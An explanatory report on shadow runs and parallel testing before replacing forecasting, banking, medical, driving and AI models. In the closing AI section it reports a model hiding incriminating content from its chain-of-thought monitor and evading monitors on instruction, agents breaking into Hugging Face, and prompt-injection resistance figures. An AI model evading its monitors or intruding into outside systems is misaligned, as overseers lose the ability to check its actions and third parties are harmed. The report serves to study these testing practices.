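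The developers used later delays to correct the lake and moisture errors. The moisture error was worst in very dry areas, where it could mislead people who forecast wildfire conditions. Pyle illustrated the improvement by comparing a 12-hour forecast made by the old method with a 6-hour forecast made by the new one for the same time. Because the new forecast also had a shorter range, the example doesn't show how much of the gain came from the correction.

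The developers made these changes after the official evaluation, so NCEP promoted a slightly different version from the one evaluators had judged. The promoted version still produced overly strong storms, which the developers expect to address by changing the dynamical core in a later version. Until then, forecasters can still consult the HRRR.

Development was long, but users had only weeks with the final version before the switch. The National Weather Service (2026) first promised a live feed of test data from 9 June 2026, twelve weeks before the switch planned for 31 August. It then moved the feed to 7 July but kept the switch date, which would have cut the period to eight weeks. After users raised the problem at a webinar, it moved the feed to 11 August and the switch to 6 October. It later postponed the switch again, to 3 November, which restored the twelve weeks.

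Neither the official evaluation nor the final feed included a winter. At the webinar, one user pointed out that forecasters had spent decades learning to allow for the NAM's flaws, and wanted to compare the two models through at least one storm and snow season. According to the National Weather Service's *Webinar Notes* (2026), the agency replied that it didn't have the computing power or bandwidth to run and distribute both sets of models. It added that data from the developers' own test runs had been public for more than a year. Forecasters could have used that data to study a winter, but the model was still changing.

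The NAM is known to be good at forecasting cold-air damming, in which cold air gets trapped against the eastern side of the Appalachians and can turn rain into freezing rain. The National Weather Service acknowledged that it had not comprehensively assessed the RRFS in these conditions, and that the new model was probably worse at forecasting them than the NAM. It called this a priority for future versions, but retired the NAM at the start of the cold season.

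The switch also ended forecasts from Nadocast, an AI system that estimates the probability of severe weather, because it used HREF data for both training and daily forecasts. Gerard (2026), in *Incredible rainfall causes flash flooding that leaves 2 dead in Florida*, reports the loss and says that forecasters, including those at the Storm Prediction Center, had found Nadocast very useful. Gerard also found the new ensemble an excellent tool, but forecasters still lost Nadocast when the REFS replaced the HREF. Gerard understood that people were testing a version of Nadocast that uses the REFS.

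### How much credit the gate deserves

ECMWF's forecasts have improved for decades, but that doesn't show how much its gate has contributed. Better satellites, faster computers and better science would have improved the forecasts anyway, and there is no comparable period in which the centre promoted new models without testing them. ECMWF's comparison with the fixed ERA5 system can't separate the benefit of the upgrades from the benefit of testing them, because every upgrade has been through the gate.

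The individual cases are better evidence. NCEP's tests in 2000 kept several changes out of operations, ECMWF's researchers delayed Cycle 43r3 until they had repaired it, and evaluators of the RRFS found errors that its developers then corrected. Without this testing, users would have received a different, and probably worse, model in each case.

Even so, the cases can't give a success rate, because centres have little reason to publicise every fault they fix during testing, and users notice only some of the faults that get through. A gate can also reject a change that would have helped. NCEP never found out how the changes it dropped in 2000 would have performed in operation, so it wouldn't know if rejecting any of them was a mistake.

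The known misses are also unrepresentative. Users noticed that forecasts for the Great Plains were too cool or too warm, and that a product had disappeared, but they would be unlikely to notice forecasts becoming half a per cent less accurate. Geer's experiment with the missing satellite instrument showed that a month of parallel running would usually miss a loss that small too.

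## Learned weather models put through the same gate

NCEP and ECMWF developed their tests for models that calculate the weather from physical equations. In 2025 both centres also began operating models that learn to forecast from past weather, and some of the usual tests give misleading results for these learned models.

### How a learned model makes a forecast

NOAA built its main learned model from GraphCast, a neural network by Google DeepMind. *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Tabas, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how GraphCast works. The network predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours ago. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. It calculates each step using 36.7 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than by solving equations of motion.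 During training, software compares the network's predictions with analyses from past years and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average squared error.

A learned weather model needs very little computing once trained. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, report that a 16-day forecast takes about 0.3% of the computing that the GFS needs. Computing therefore hardly limits replays, since replaying a whole year would take about as much as one day's GFS forecasts.

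Training takes the most computing, and it took NOAA about four weeks on up to 32 graphics processors, so ECMWF still begins with coarse versions. According to slides from GEWEX (2026), ECMWF trained trial versions of the AIFS on a grid of about one degree, retrained the most promising at about 30 km, and then tested those more rigorously to choose a candidate.

### The AIFS at ECMWF

ECMWF ran experimental versions of the AIFS four times a day from October 2023 and published the forecasts. The first operational version, AIFS Single, followed on 25 February 2025, and an ensemble version, AIFS ENS, on 1 July. Neither replaced the physics-based IFS. ECMWF (2025) described the AIFS as running "side by side" with it and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including cyclone tracks.

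A fault reached users despite sixteen months of experimental runs. AIFS Single sometimes produced spurious rain at isolated points, and ECMWF had to train a new version, 1.1, that summer to remove it. Reversing a single change had fixed the IFS's cold bubbles, but retraining can alter every parameter in the model, so it may also change forecasts that were already good.

In May 2026 a learned candidate replaced a learned incumbent. Version 2 of the AIFS ran in parallel from 14 April and took over from AIFS Single 1.1 and AIFS ENS 1 on 12 May, together with Cycle 50r1. At the same time, ECMWF stopped running outside developers' learned models in real time.

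Cycle 50r1 changed the analyses that AIFS starts from, so ECMWF could not simply keep the old version. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in near-surface temperature grew by up to 20% when version 1 started from the new analyses. The developers therefore trained version 2 partly on about five months of analyses from early versions of Cycle 50r1. They first tried using only these data in the last training step, but mixing them with ordinary operational data worked better.

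How version 2 compares with version 1.1 depends on which analyses version 1.1 starts from. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2's near-surface temperature errors in the Arctic were up to 30% larger than those of version 1.1 running on the old analyses. When both versions started from the new analyses, version 2 was clearly better overall. The second comparison was more relevant to ECMWF's decision, because the old analyses were about to end. The paper calls the upgrade "the right step forward" and adds that the losses were less evident when measured against observations.

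### NOAA's learned models

On 17 December 2025 NOAA put three systems into operation:

- The AIGFS is a single forecast, made by a version of GraphCast that NOAA trained further on its own analyses.
- The AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 such forecasts.
- The HGEFS combines those 31 with the 31 forecasts of the physics-based GEFS.

NOAA kept the GFS and the GEFS running. Wang and colleagues report that the combined ensemble outperformed both the learned ensemble and the GEFS alone for all the major atmospheric variables. This is a good reason to keep the old model when adding a learned one, since the two kinds make different errors.

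In the study behind the AIGFS, Tabas and colleagues tested two learned versions on all of 2023, with two forecasts a day, and then ran them live for parts of 2024. Ten days ahead, the learned versions' errors in the 500 hPa height were about 10% smaller than the GFS's. But for many variables they were worse than the GFS for the first day or two. Tabas and colleagues suspect this was partly because the training concentrated on longer forecasts. The learned versions were also worse in the upper atmosphere, where the training had given errors almost no weight.

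Learned weather models forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the GFS but their intensity worse. NOAA knew about the weakness in intensity forecasts when it launched the AIGFS, and tried to correct it seven months later with version 1.1. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, version 1.0 already had a similar correction and forecast intensity about as well as the GFS, which conflicts with the agency's other accounts.

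The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) appeared at 19:20 UTC on 27 July 2026, but the upgrade took effect from that day's 12 UTC run. The timing may not have broken NCEP's rule on notice, but users received a retrained model without warning.

### The 2025 hurricane season

The best independent comparison of learned and physics-based models comes from the US National Hurricane Center (NHC). In 2025 NHC tried out an experimental hurricane model that Google DeepMind had developed with its help. After each season NHC compares every forecast with its final record of where the storm went and how strong it was. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives these average errors for the Atlantic, with track errors in nautical miles (1.85 km) and intensity errors in knots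 of wind speed.

| | NHC's official forecast | Google DeepMind | GFS | ECMWF's IFS | Number of forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Track, 1 day ahead | 31.1 | 26.4 | 46.0 | 37.8 | 170 |
| Track, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 128.6 | 102.7 | 103 |
| Track, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 362.3 | 174.5 | 59 |
| Intensity, 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 14.8 | 174 |
| Intensity, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 25.8 | 29.6 | 104 |
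| Intensity, 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 32.2 | 35.3 | 59 |

In three-day forecasts, DeepMind's track error was about half the GFS's and 18% smaller than the official forecast's. By five days, its advantage over the IFS had almost disappeared. Its intensity forecasts were far more accurate than those of the GFS and IFS, but three physics-based hurricane models were slightly more accurate at five days.

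Each row compares the models on the same forecasts, which makes the test fair, but the sample is small. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two of the season's 13 storms. NHC also makes a new forecast every six hours, so many of the 59 five-day forecasts describe the same few storms. Results from elsewhere are therefore important. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's five-day track error was 87 nautical miles, against 112 for the official forecast and 136 for the IFS. A year later, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's model again had the smallest track errors of any public model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

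The comparison with the official forecast is harder to interpret because the forecasters could see DeepMind's output, so some of the official forecast's accuracy may have come from it. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett explains that NHC tested the learned models before using any of them for decisions, then began to consult them during the season. The shadow run thus became a parallel run in which people acted on both kinds of model.

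Not every learned model did so well. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that the AIFS forecast hurricane tracks better than the IFS in 2025 but had essentially no skill at forecasting intensity. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, the IFS also had little or no skill at intensity, so learning from data may not be the main cause of the AIFS's weakness.

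### Replaying years the model has already seen

A forecasting centre can test a physics-based model on any past year. Developers may have adjusted the model after seeing some of those years, but it does not contain a record of them. A learned model's parameters are fitted directly to its training years, so a good score on one of those years may partly reflect memorisation, and the model may do worse on new weather.

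The version of GraphCast that NOAA used was trained on data from 1979 to 2017, then trained further on data from 2016 to 2021. NOAA's public archive of past forecasts by learned models originally began in September 2020, but its GraphCast forecasts now start in January 2022 to avoid overlapping with the training data.

Tabas and colleagues divided their data by date. They trained on March 2021 to August 2022, used the last four months of 2022 to check that the model wasn't just fitting peculiarities of the training period, and kept 2023 for the test. But developers who need more training data may later train on the test year, which then can't serve as an independent test. NOAA trained version 1.1 of the AIGFS on four years of its analyses. Analyses from the current version of the GFS begin in March 2021, so any four consecutive years of them include 2023.

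ECMWF had the same problem with version 2 of the AIFS, whose training data included about five months of the period ECMWF had replayed for the IFS candidate. The published scorecards for AIFS Single 2 cover only the first three months of 2026, or about 180 forecasts, fewer than half as many as for the IFS candidate. If Geer's figures for the IFS apply to the AIFS too, that is too few to establish a 0.5% change in the five-day score. The scorecards also don't cover a northern summer.

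Rare events are the hardest test cases to replace. Hurricane Sandy, one of NCEP's test cases for the 2016 GFS, struck within the training years of both GraphCast and the AIFS, so forecasting it well in a replay would prove little about either model. Developers could leave selected storms out of the training data, but the model would then have fewer of the extreme cases it may need most. A physics-based model applies the same equations to a storm stronger than any on record, while a learned model has to extrapolate from weaker ones. DeepMind's results are encouraging because the 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, the strongest class, but three storms are too few to be conclusive.

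A live run avoids contamination, since nobody can train a model on weather that hasn't happened yet. A live run is therefore more valuable for a learned model than for a physics-based one, although it takes just as long.

### Good scores and unrealistic weather

Evaluators of physics-based models have to watch for smoothing that improves the scores without improving the forecasts. Developers trained the first learned models to minimise squared error, which rewards smoothing and is almost the same measure that the centres then used to judge the models. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* names this training as the cause of the model's overly smooth forecasts, which have too little detail at scales below 1,000 km. Tabas and colleagues also found that their models' rainfall was too smooth, and thought squared-error training was the most likely reason the models produced weak hurricanes.

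Both centres have responded by trying to reduce the smoothing. AIFS Single 2 smooths less than version 1.1 and has slightly worse error and correlation scores as a result, but Chantry and colleagues consider its forecasts more useful. For version 1.1 of the AIGFS, NOAA changed the training to compare forecast and analysis as sets of waves of different sizes instead of point by point. It reports less blurring and better hurricane intensity forecasts.

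A model's measured accuracy also depends on the analysis it is scored against. One model that Tabas and colleagues tested was worse than the GFS at forecasting near-surface temperature for the first four or five days when scored against NOAA's own analyses. When scored against ERA5, it had smaller errors than the GFS after the first day. DeepMind had originally trained the model on ERA5, and its temperatures still resembled ERA5's.

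Even accurate forecasts can be physically wrong. In the tropics, air rises near the equator and sinks farther north and south, in a pattern called the Hadley circulation. Clare and colleagues found that version 1.1 of AIFS Single made this vertical motion too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Version 2 corrected the fault without directly improving the scores, so the scorecard alone would not have shown the fault or the repair. The developers also had to constrain AIFS ENS, for example by preventing negative values for quantities that can't be negative. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* still lists unphysical patterns over high ground, particularly after day 10.

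### Was the bar lower?

The public evidence suggests that the AIGFS was tested less extensively than version 16 of the GFS. The Environmental Modeling Center's *Model Evaluation Group (MEG)* describes how evaluators examined about a year and a half of replays and 50 case studies for version 16. The AIGFS had a test year, live runs and some tropical cyclones. Wang and colleagues announced a fuller review by the MEG before the launch, but the group gives direct access to its presentations only to people with a NOAA email address. NOAA added the AIGFS to its standard public verification pages in June 2026, six months after the launch. In *Development of Operational Verification Capability* (2026), Shi, Bentley and colleagues, who did that work, call standardised verification critical to building trust in such models.

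ECMWF gave the first AIFS a long public trial and version 2 the four weeks of final testing that its rules require. But it tested version 2 on fewer forecasts than it used for the IFS candidate, and it accepted a large loss of forecast skill in the Arctic.

In the launch announcement, NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, defended the new models as more accurate for large-scale weather and tropical tracks, faster, and much cheaper to run. The better argument for a lower bar is that NOAA was adding a model rather than replacing one, so a forecaster who distrusts the AIGFS on hurricane intensity can still use the GFS.

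That protection weakens as people come to rely on the added model. Hogsett welcomes the learned models but warns that they are changing quickly, a full evaluation takes a long time, and one storm proves little. Cangialosi and colleagues add that forecasts from some of them did not arrive reliably on time in 2025. If forecasters begin to depend on such a model before it has passed the full gate, it becomes an incumbent without being formally promoted, and its next version needs to be tested as a replacement.

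## Shadow running in banking, medicine and driving

Banks, hospitals and carmakers also run new software beside something people already trust. A bank usually compares two models, as a weather centre does, but hospitals and carmakers often compare the software with a person. Finding out afterwards which was right is harder in all three fields than in weather forecasting.

### Replacing a model at a bank

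Banks use models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. From 2011 to 2026, US supervisors' main guidance on testing these models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve developed with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks. The OCC's version (OCC, 2011) recommended "parallel outcomes analysis" whenever a bank adjusts a model. The bank compares the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted model with what happened. If the adjusted model does no better, it probably needs more changes, or a complete redesign, before it replaces the original.

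On paper this is stricter than ECMWF's practice, since ECMWF can promote a candidate whose scores have hardly improved. But the OCC let each bank choose its own tests and therefore decide what counted as better. To limit wishful thinking, the OCC wanted a model's validators to have no stake in the result.

The agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes but no longer mentions parallel outcomes analysis. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

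The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. A bank that replaces one language model with another must therefore rely on its own risk management to decide what tests to run. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of these systems.

When a lender runs two models in parallel, following the incumbent's decisions and only recording the candidate's, some loan outcomes will be missing.

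| | Candidate would approve | Candidate would refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent approves | 600 people, outcome known | 100 people, outcome known |
| Incumbent refuses | 100 people, outcome unknown | 200 people, outcome unknown |

If 15 of the 100 borrowers in the top right cell default, the bank can calculate how much the candidate would have saved by refusing them and how much interest it would have given up by refusing the other 85. The bank cannot do the same for the 100 people in the bottom left cell, because they never received a loan. Credit records may show whether they repaid other lenders. The bank could also lend to a few of them, chosen at random, but it would bear the losses.

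### The parallel run in the capital rules

US law requires one kind of parallel run at banks. A bank's capital is the part of its funding, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, that can absorb losses. Regulators compare it with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Under the "advanced approaches" rules, the largest banks use their own models to help calculate that total.

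A bank has a reason to prefer an optimistic model, because lower risk estimates raise its capital ratio. A bank with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 12%. If a new model reduces the risk-weighted assets to $80 billion, the ratio rises to 15%, although the bank has no more capital.

A bank must therefore complete a parallel run before using its models for this purpose. The OCC's rule, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires at least four consecutive calendar quarters in which the bank meets the standards for such models "to the satisfaction of the OCC". The Federal Reserve's equivalent rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the bank to report its capital ratios every quarter during the run.

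The requirements are lighter for later versions. According to CustomsMobile's *Ongoing qualification*, a bank must keep meeting the original standards, and it must notify the Federal Reserve if it changes a system in a way that materially alters its risk-weighted assets, or if it significantly changes its modelling assumptions. The rule on changes does not require another parallel run, whereas a weather centre repeats the whole procedure for each major upgrade.

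In 2015 Bank of America disclosed that regulators had asked it to modify several credit models, including those for commercial loans, before it could leave its parallel run. The modifications increased the bank's risk-weighted assets, which suggests that the regulators considered the original models too optimistic.

The run could not show whether the modified models were right. The advanced approaches require a bank to hold enough capital to cover a loss that it should exceed in only one year in 1,000. If the model is right, any single year therefore has a 99.9% chance of passing without a larger loss. Regulators have to judge the bank's data and methods instead.

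Ordinary losses are easier to check, but still slow. Suppose one model predicts that 1% of borrowers will default within a year and another predicts 1.2%. If the first is correct and borrowers default independently, the random variation (standard deviation) in the default rate among n loans is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / n)

The gap between the two predictions is twice this variation when n is about 10,000, so the bank would need to follow that many loans for a full year. In practice it would need more loans, because borrowers tend to default together in a recession, which means their outcomes are not independent evidence.

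This requirement may soon disappear. In March 2026 the agencies proposed removing the advanced approaches (OCC, 2026), which include the parallel run. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives the date of the vote as 10 December.

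Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* explains that the proposal would stop banks from using their own models for credit risk but let them keep using them for market risk, where frequent data allow good calibration. A trading model might estimate the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, that means two or three larger losses on average. If the true rate is 2%, the average is five, but there is still a 44% chance of four or fewer. A year of trading is therefore not conclusive, but it provides 250 comparisons, while a year of lending provides one default rate.

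### Silent trials in hospitals

Medical researchers call a shadow run a silent trial. The model receives data from current patients, and staff treat those patients without seeing its output. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, for example, researchers predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months and stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. Hiding the predictions protects patients from the model's errors. It also keeps the predictions from influencing the results they are tested against, since staff who read that a child will stay for ten days might plan the child's care around that number.

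Hospitals have no standard method for silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers varied widely in their terms and reporting and had no formal guidance to follow. US researchers still need an ethics board's review. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, the board must also determine whether the system is legally a medical device.

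A model can perform much worse in a silent trial than in a retrospective test. In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts whether a child's kidney has an obstruction. They first tested it on a random 20% of their original data on 1,643 kidneys, then ran it silently on 523 more.

| | Retrospective test | First silent trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 90% | 50% |
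| Sensitivity: obstructed kidneys that the model flagged | 92% | 100% |
| Specificity: healthy or unobstructed kidneys that it cleared | 69% | 0% |

AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 50% is no better than tossing a coin. The model reached 100% sensitivity only because it flagged every kidney, so someone who looked only at missed obstructions would have thought it had improved.

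The patients had changed too. Obstructed kidneys made up 11% of the original data and 26% of the silent trial, and the share from children under two rose from 73% to 93%. Kwong and colleagues used the trial to check for such shifts and for bias, and to learn whether the tool was practical and what staff thought of it. They then ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys.

Most of the other losses were much smaller. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin and colleagues (2023) silently ran 12 models that predict laboratory results, and AUROC was generally several percentage points lower than in retrospective tests. This may be because some data that appeared available in the hospital's research database were not available at the moment of prediction. Retrospective tests can hide this fault completely, so Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final deployment decision on the silent trial's results.

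*From prediction to practice* (2026) describes a silent test of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Over 13 months and 5,882 appointments, the model's AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.65 in the earlier test. Its most useful predictor had been a missing reason for the appointment. Staff gave no reason for about 13% to 15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but later for only 5% or 6%, perhaps because they had begun to fill in the form more carefully.

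Researchers have also run AI agents silently. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026), the system searched 884 clinical notes over three months for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. It agreed with human reviewers on the severity of the side effects in 62% of the notes, and on whether the treatment had caused them in 87%. Some of the mismatches may be the reviewers' mistakes.

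None of these trials could show whether patients would benefit. A doctor might ignore a correct warning or respond to it with a treatment that doesn't help. *AI as an intervention* therefore recommends silent trials to check how a model behaves in real conditions, and treats randomised trials as the way to measure its effect on patients' health. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' care involves the model.

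### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to it. This is awkward for developers who want to retrain a model regularly. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

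Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a device maker should describe the specific changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The testing section must include the standards a new version has to meet. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

Suppose a company that sells a model for detecting strokes on brain scans expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. Its plan might let it retrain the model on images from that scanner, provided the new version detects at least 95% of strokes in a reserved set of scans and does no worse than the current version on images from older scanners. The company can't lower the 95% threshold after seeing the result. If it wants the model to detect tumours as well, it has to return to the FDA.

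A plan like this sets a pass mark that updates must meet, which ECMWF chose not to do. It suits narrow, foreseeable changes, but poorly chosen tests would weaken the check on every update made under it. The FDA does not require a silent trial for every change, though a maker could include one among its tests.

### Driving software in shadow mode

Driving software can also run while a person drives. It receives the camera images and calculates what it would do, but has no control over the steering or brakes. The car records selected moments, such as when the driver does something different, and sends them to the developers. US federal vehicle safety standards have not required this. Tesla, the carmaker best known for it, adopted it voluntarily.

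In April 2019 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described to investors how the company had used shadow mode to predict when a car in the next lane would cut in. Tesla collected recordings of cars changing lanes. Because each recording showed the lane change, software could automatically label the images from a few seconds earlier. Tesla trained a neural network on these examples and sent it to customers' cars, where it made predictions without affecting the driving.

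The cars then reported when the network had missed a cut-in or predicted one that never happened. Tesla added these cases to the training data and repeated the process until it was ready to let the network influence the driving. Karpathy gave no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the network improved or how good it had to be.

Like a temperature forecast, a prediction that another car will cut in can be checked against what happens. A driving decision has no single right answer to check against. Suppose the driver brakes 30 metres from a stopped lorry and the software would have braked at 40. Both would have stopped in time, and the driver may simply have been slow to react. In another case, the software's choice may differ from the driver's only because the driver is speeding and the software would have kept to the limit.

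Agreement between the driver and the software is also weak evidence that the software is right, because both may have overlooked the same cyclist. The OCC gave banks similar advice about comparing a model with a benchmark. The benchmark is only another prediction, so a difference does not prove the model wrong, and a close match can be falsely reassuring.

Harmless disagreements can also make the dangerous ones hard to find. If the software differs from the driver once every 10 km, a fleet that covers a million kilometres will record 100,000 disagreements. If one in 1,000 reflects a dangerous error, engineers have to find 100 dangerous cases among the 100,000.

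Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has used the reverse arrangement, in which the software drives and a person can take over. After a takeover, engineers simulate what would have happened if the software had kept driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles with a human safety driver and 65,000 miles without one. It reports 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 only in simulation, so Waymo would have missed more than half of them without the simulations. But each simulated collision depends on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

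### When the true outcome becomes known

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* names two things that determine how long a silent trial must last: how common the outcome is, and how far ahead the model predicts. The same reasoning applies to loans and cars. If a tester wants k cases in which the outcome occurs, n new cases arrive each day, a share p of them have the outcome, and it takes w days to appear, the test lasts about

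k / (n × p) + w

A hospital trial gives realistic figures for estimating how long a shadow run takes. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (Shamout et al., 2021) describes silently running a model on 375 chest X-rays over 34 days. The model predicted whether a patient would deteriorate within 96 hours, and 38 of the X-rays came from patients who did. At that rate, collecting 100 such X-rays would take about 93 days, including four days of waiting for the last outcome. If the model predicted an equally common outcome six months ahead, collecting 100 cases would take about nine months.

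If a bank makes 1,000 loans a month and 1% of them default within a year, it would need 10 months to make enough loans to produce 100 defaults, and another 12 months to see them all. In driving, each outcome is known quickly, but serious crashes are very rare. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. And in shadow mode, the human rather than the system is driving when a crash happens.

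| Field | Known quickly | Known late or rarely | Never known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | A day's trading loss | Whether a borrower defaults | Whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan |
| Medicine | Whether a patient deteriorates within 96 hours | Whether a patient survives for six months | How a treated patient would have fared without treatment |
| Driving | Whether another car cuts in | How often serious crashes happen | Whether a manoeuvre that the driver didn't make would have caused a crash |

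Outcomes tend to be missing for the cases in which the candidate would have acted differently, and these cases matter most to the decision. A weather centre learns Thursday's temperature whichever model was right. But if doctors order a confirming scan only for patients they already suspect of having a disease, a patient flagged only by the model may never get the scan, and the model's correct warning will look like a false alarm. A hospital can reduce this problem by scanning a random sample of the patients whom doctors would have sent home. Carmakers can't try dangerous manoeuvres at random on public roads, so they have to use simulations and test tracks.

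## How AI developers replace a model now

OpenAI replaces its models much faster than a weather centre does. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later. The final phase of ECMWF's parallel run for Cycle 50r1 alone took longer than that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test each candidate extensively before release, but only some of these tests compare the candidate with the model it would replace, and fewer can stop the release.

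### From automated tests to a staged rollout

OpenAI described its review steps in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published after withdrawing a faulty update. The table combines that account with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a model.

| Step at OpenAI | Comparison with the incumbent | Can a bad result stop the release? |
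| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests of skill and personality | Usually | If managers decide so |
| Automated safety tests | Usually | Yes, for some kinds of harm |
| Tests for severe risks, such as cyberattacks | Mainly with a fixed threshold | It can, but it may lead to stronger safeguards instead |
| Red-teaming: testers try to make the model misbehave | Partly, since testers repeat attacks that worked before | If managers decide so |
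| Use by staff | Informal | Since 2026, alignment tests can block wider internal use |
| A/B test with a few users | Yes | If managers decide so |
| Staged rollout | With earlier user feedback | It can lead to a pause or rollback |

OpenAI compared Astra with the incumbent, GPT-5.6 Sol, in many of its tests. One test measured resistance to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an AI agent. Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

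Some of these comparisons favour the candidate. OpenAI built one set of tests around real conversations that its existing models had not handled well. Suppose two equally good models each mishandle a random 10% of conversations. If a test contains only 100 conversations that the incumbent mishandled, the candidate will mishandle about ten of them and look far better. The test also can't reveal new failures in conversations that the incumbent handled well, because it leaves those conversations out. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use.

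For severe risks, developers mainly check whether the candidate model has crossed a danger threshold. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. Google's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also tie safeguards to dangerous abilities. These thresholds suit risks that come from new abilities, but they won't detect a candidate that has become less reliable at its existing work.

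Like weather centres, AI developers accept new models that do worse than the old ones on some measures. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Flash, then in preview, showed that the model broke the company's safety guidelines more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash, scoring 4.1% worse on text prompts and 9.6% worse on image prompts.

Astra's known drawback was that it was harder to monitor than Sol. Like other reasoning models, it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which OpenAI checks for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that it broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But this drawback weakens one of the checks on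 the model, unlike a worse humidity forecast, which leaves a weather centre's other checks intact.

### Who gets the candidate first

Staff normally use a candidate model before customers do. OpenAI tightened this step after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Before most staff could use the model Astra as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and then go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks through Astra, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. The system card also includes outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety lab.

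Developers next give the model to selected outsiders. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and kept testing it with partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations had immediate access to Astra and that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions for a smaller group of testers.

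Anthropic also separates users by risk. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable, the version for general use, refuses certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Limiting access reduces misuse, but developers may learn little from it about how the model will perform for ordinary customers, whose work is different.

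Early access is also less informative if the candidate keeps changing. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too soon, despite its excellent benchmark scores. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days, and he thought some reviewers had missed them. If so, those reviewers had tested an earlier version, and nobody outside OpenAI had long to test the final one. ECMWF and NCEP freeze their candidates to prevent this.

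### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

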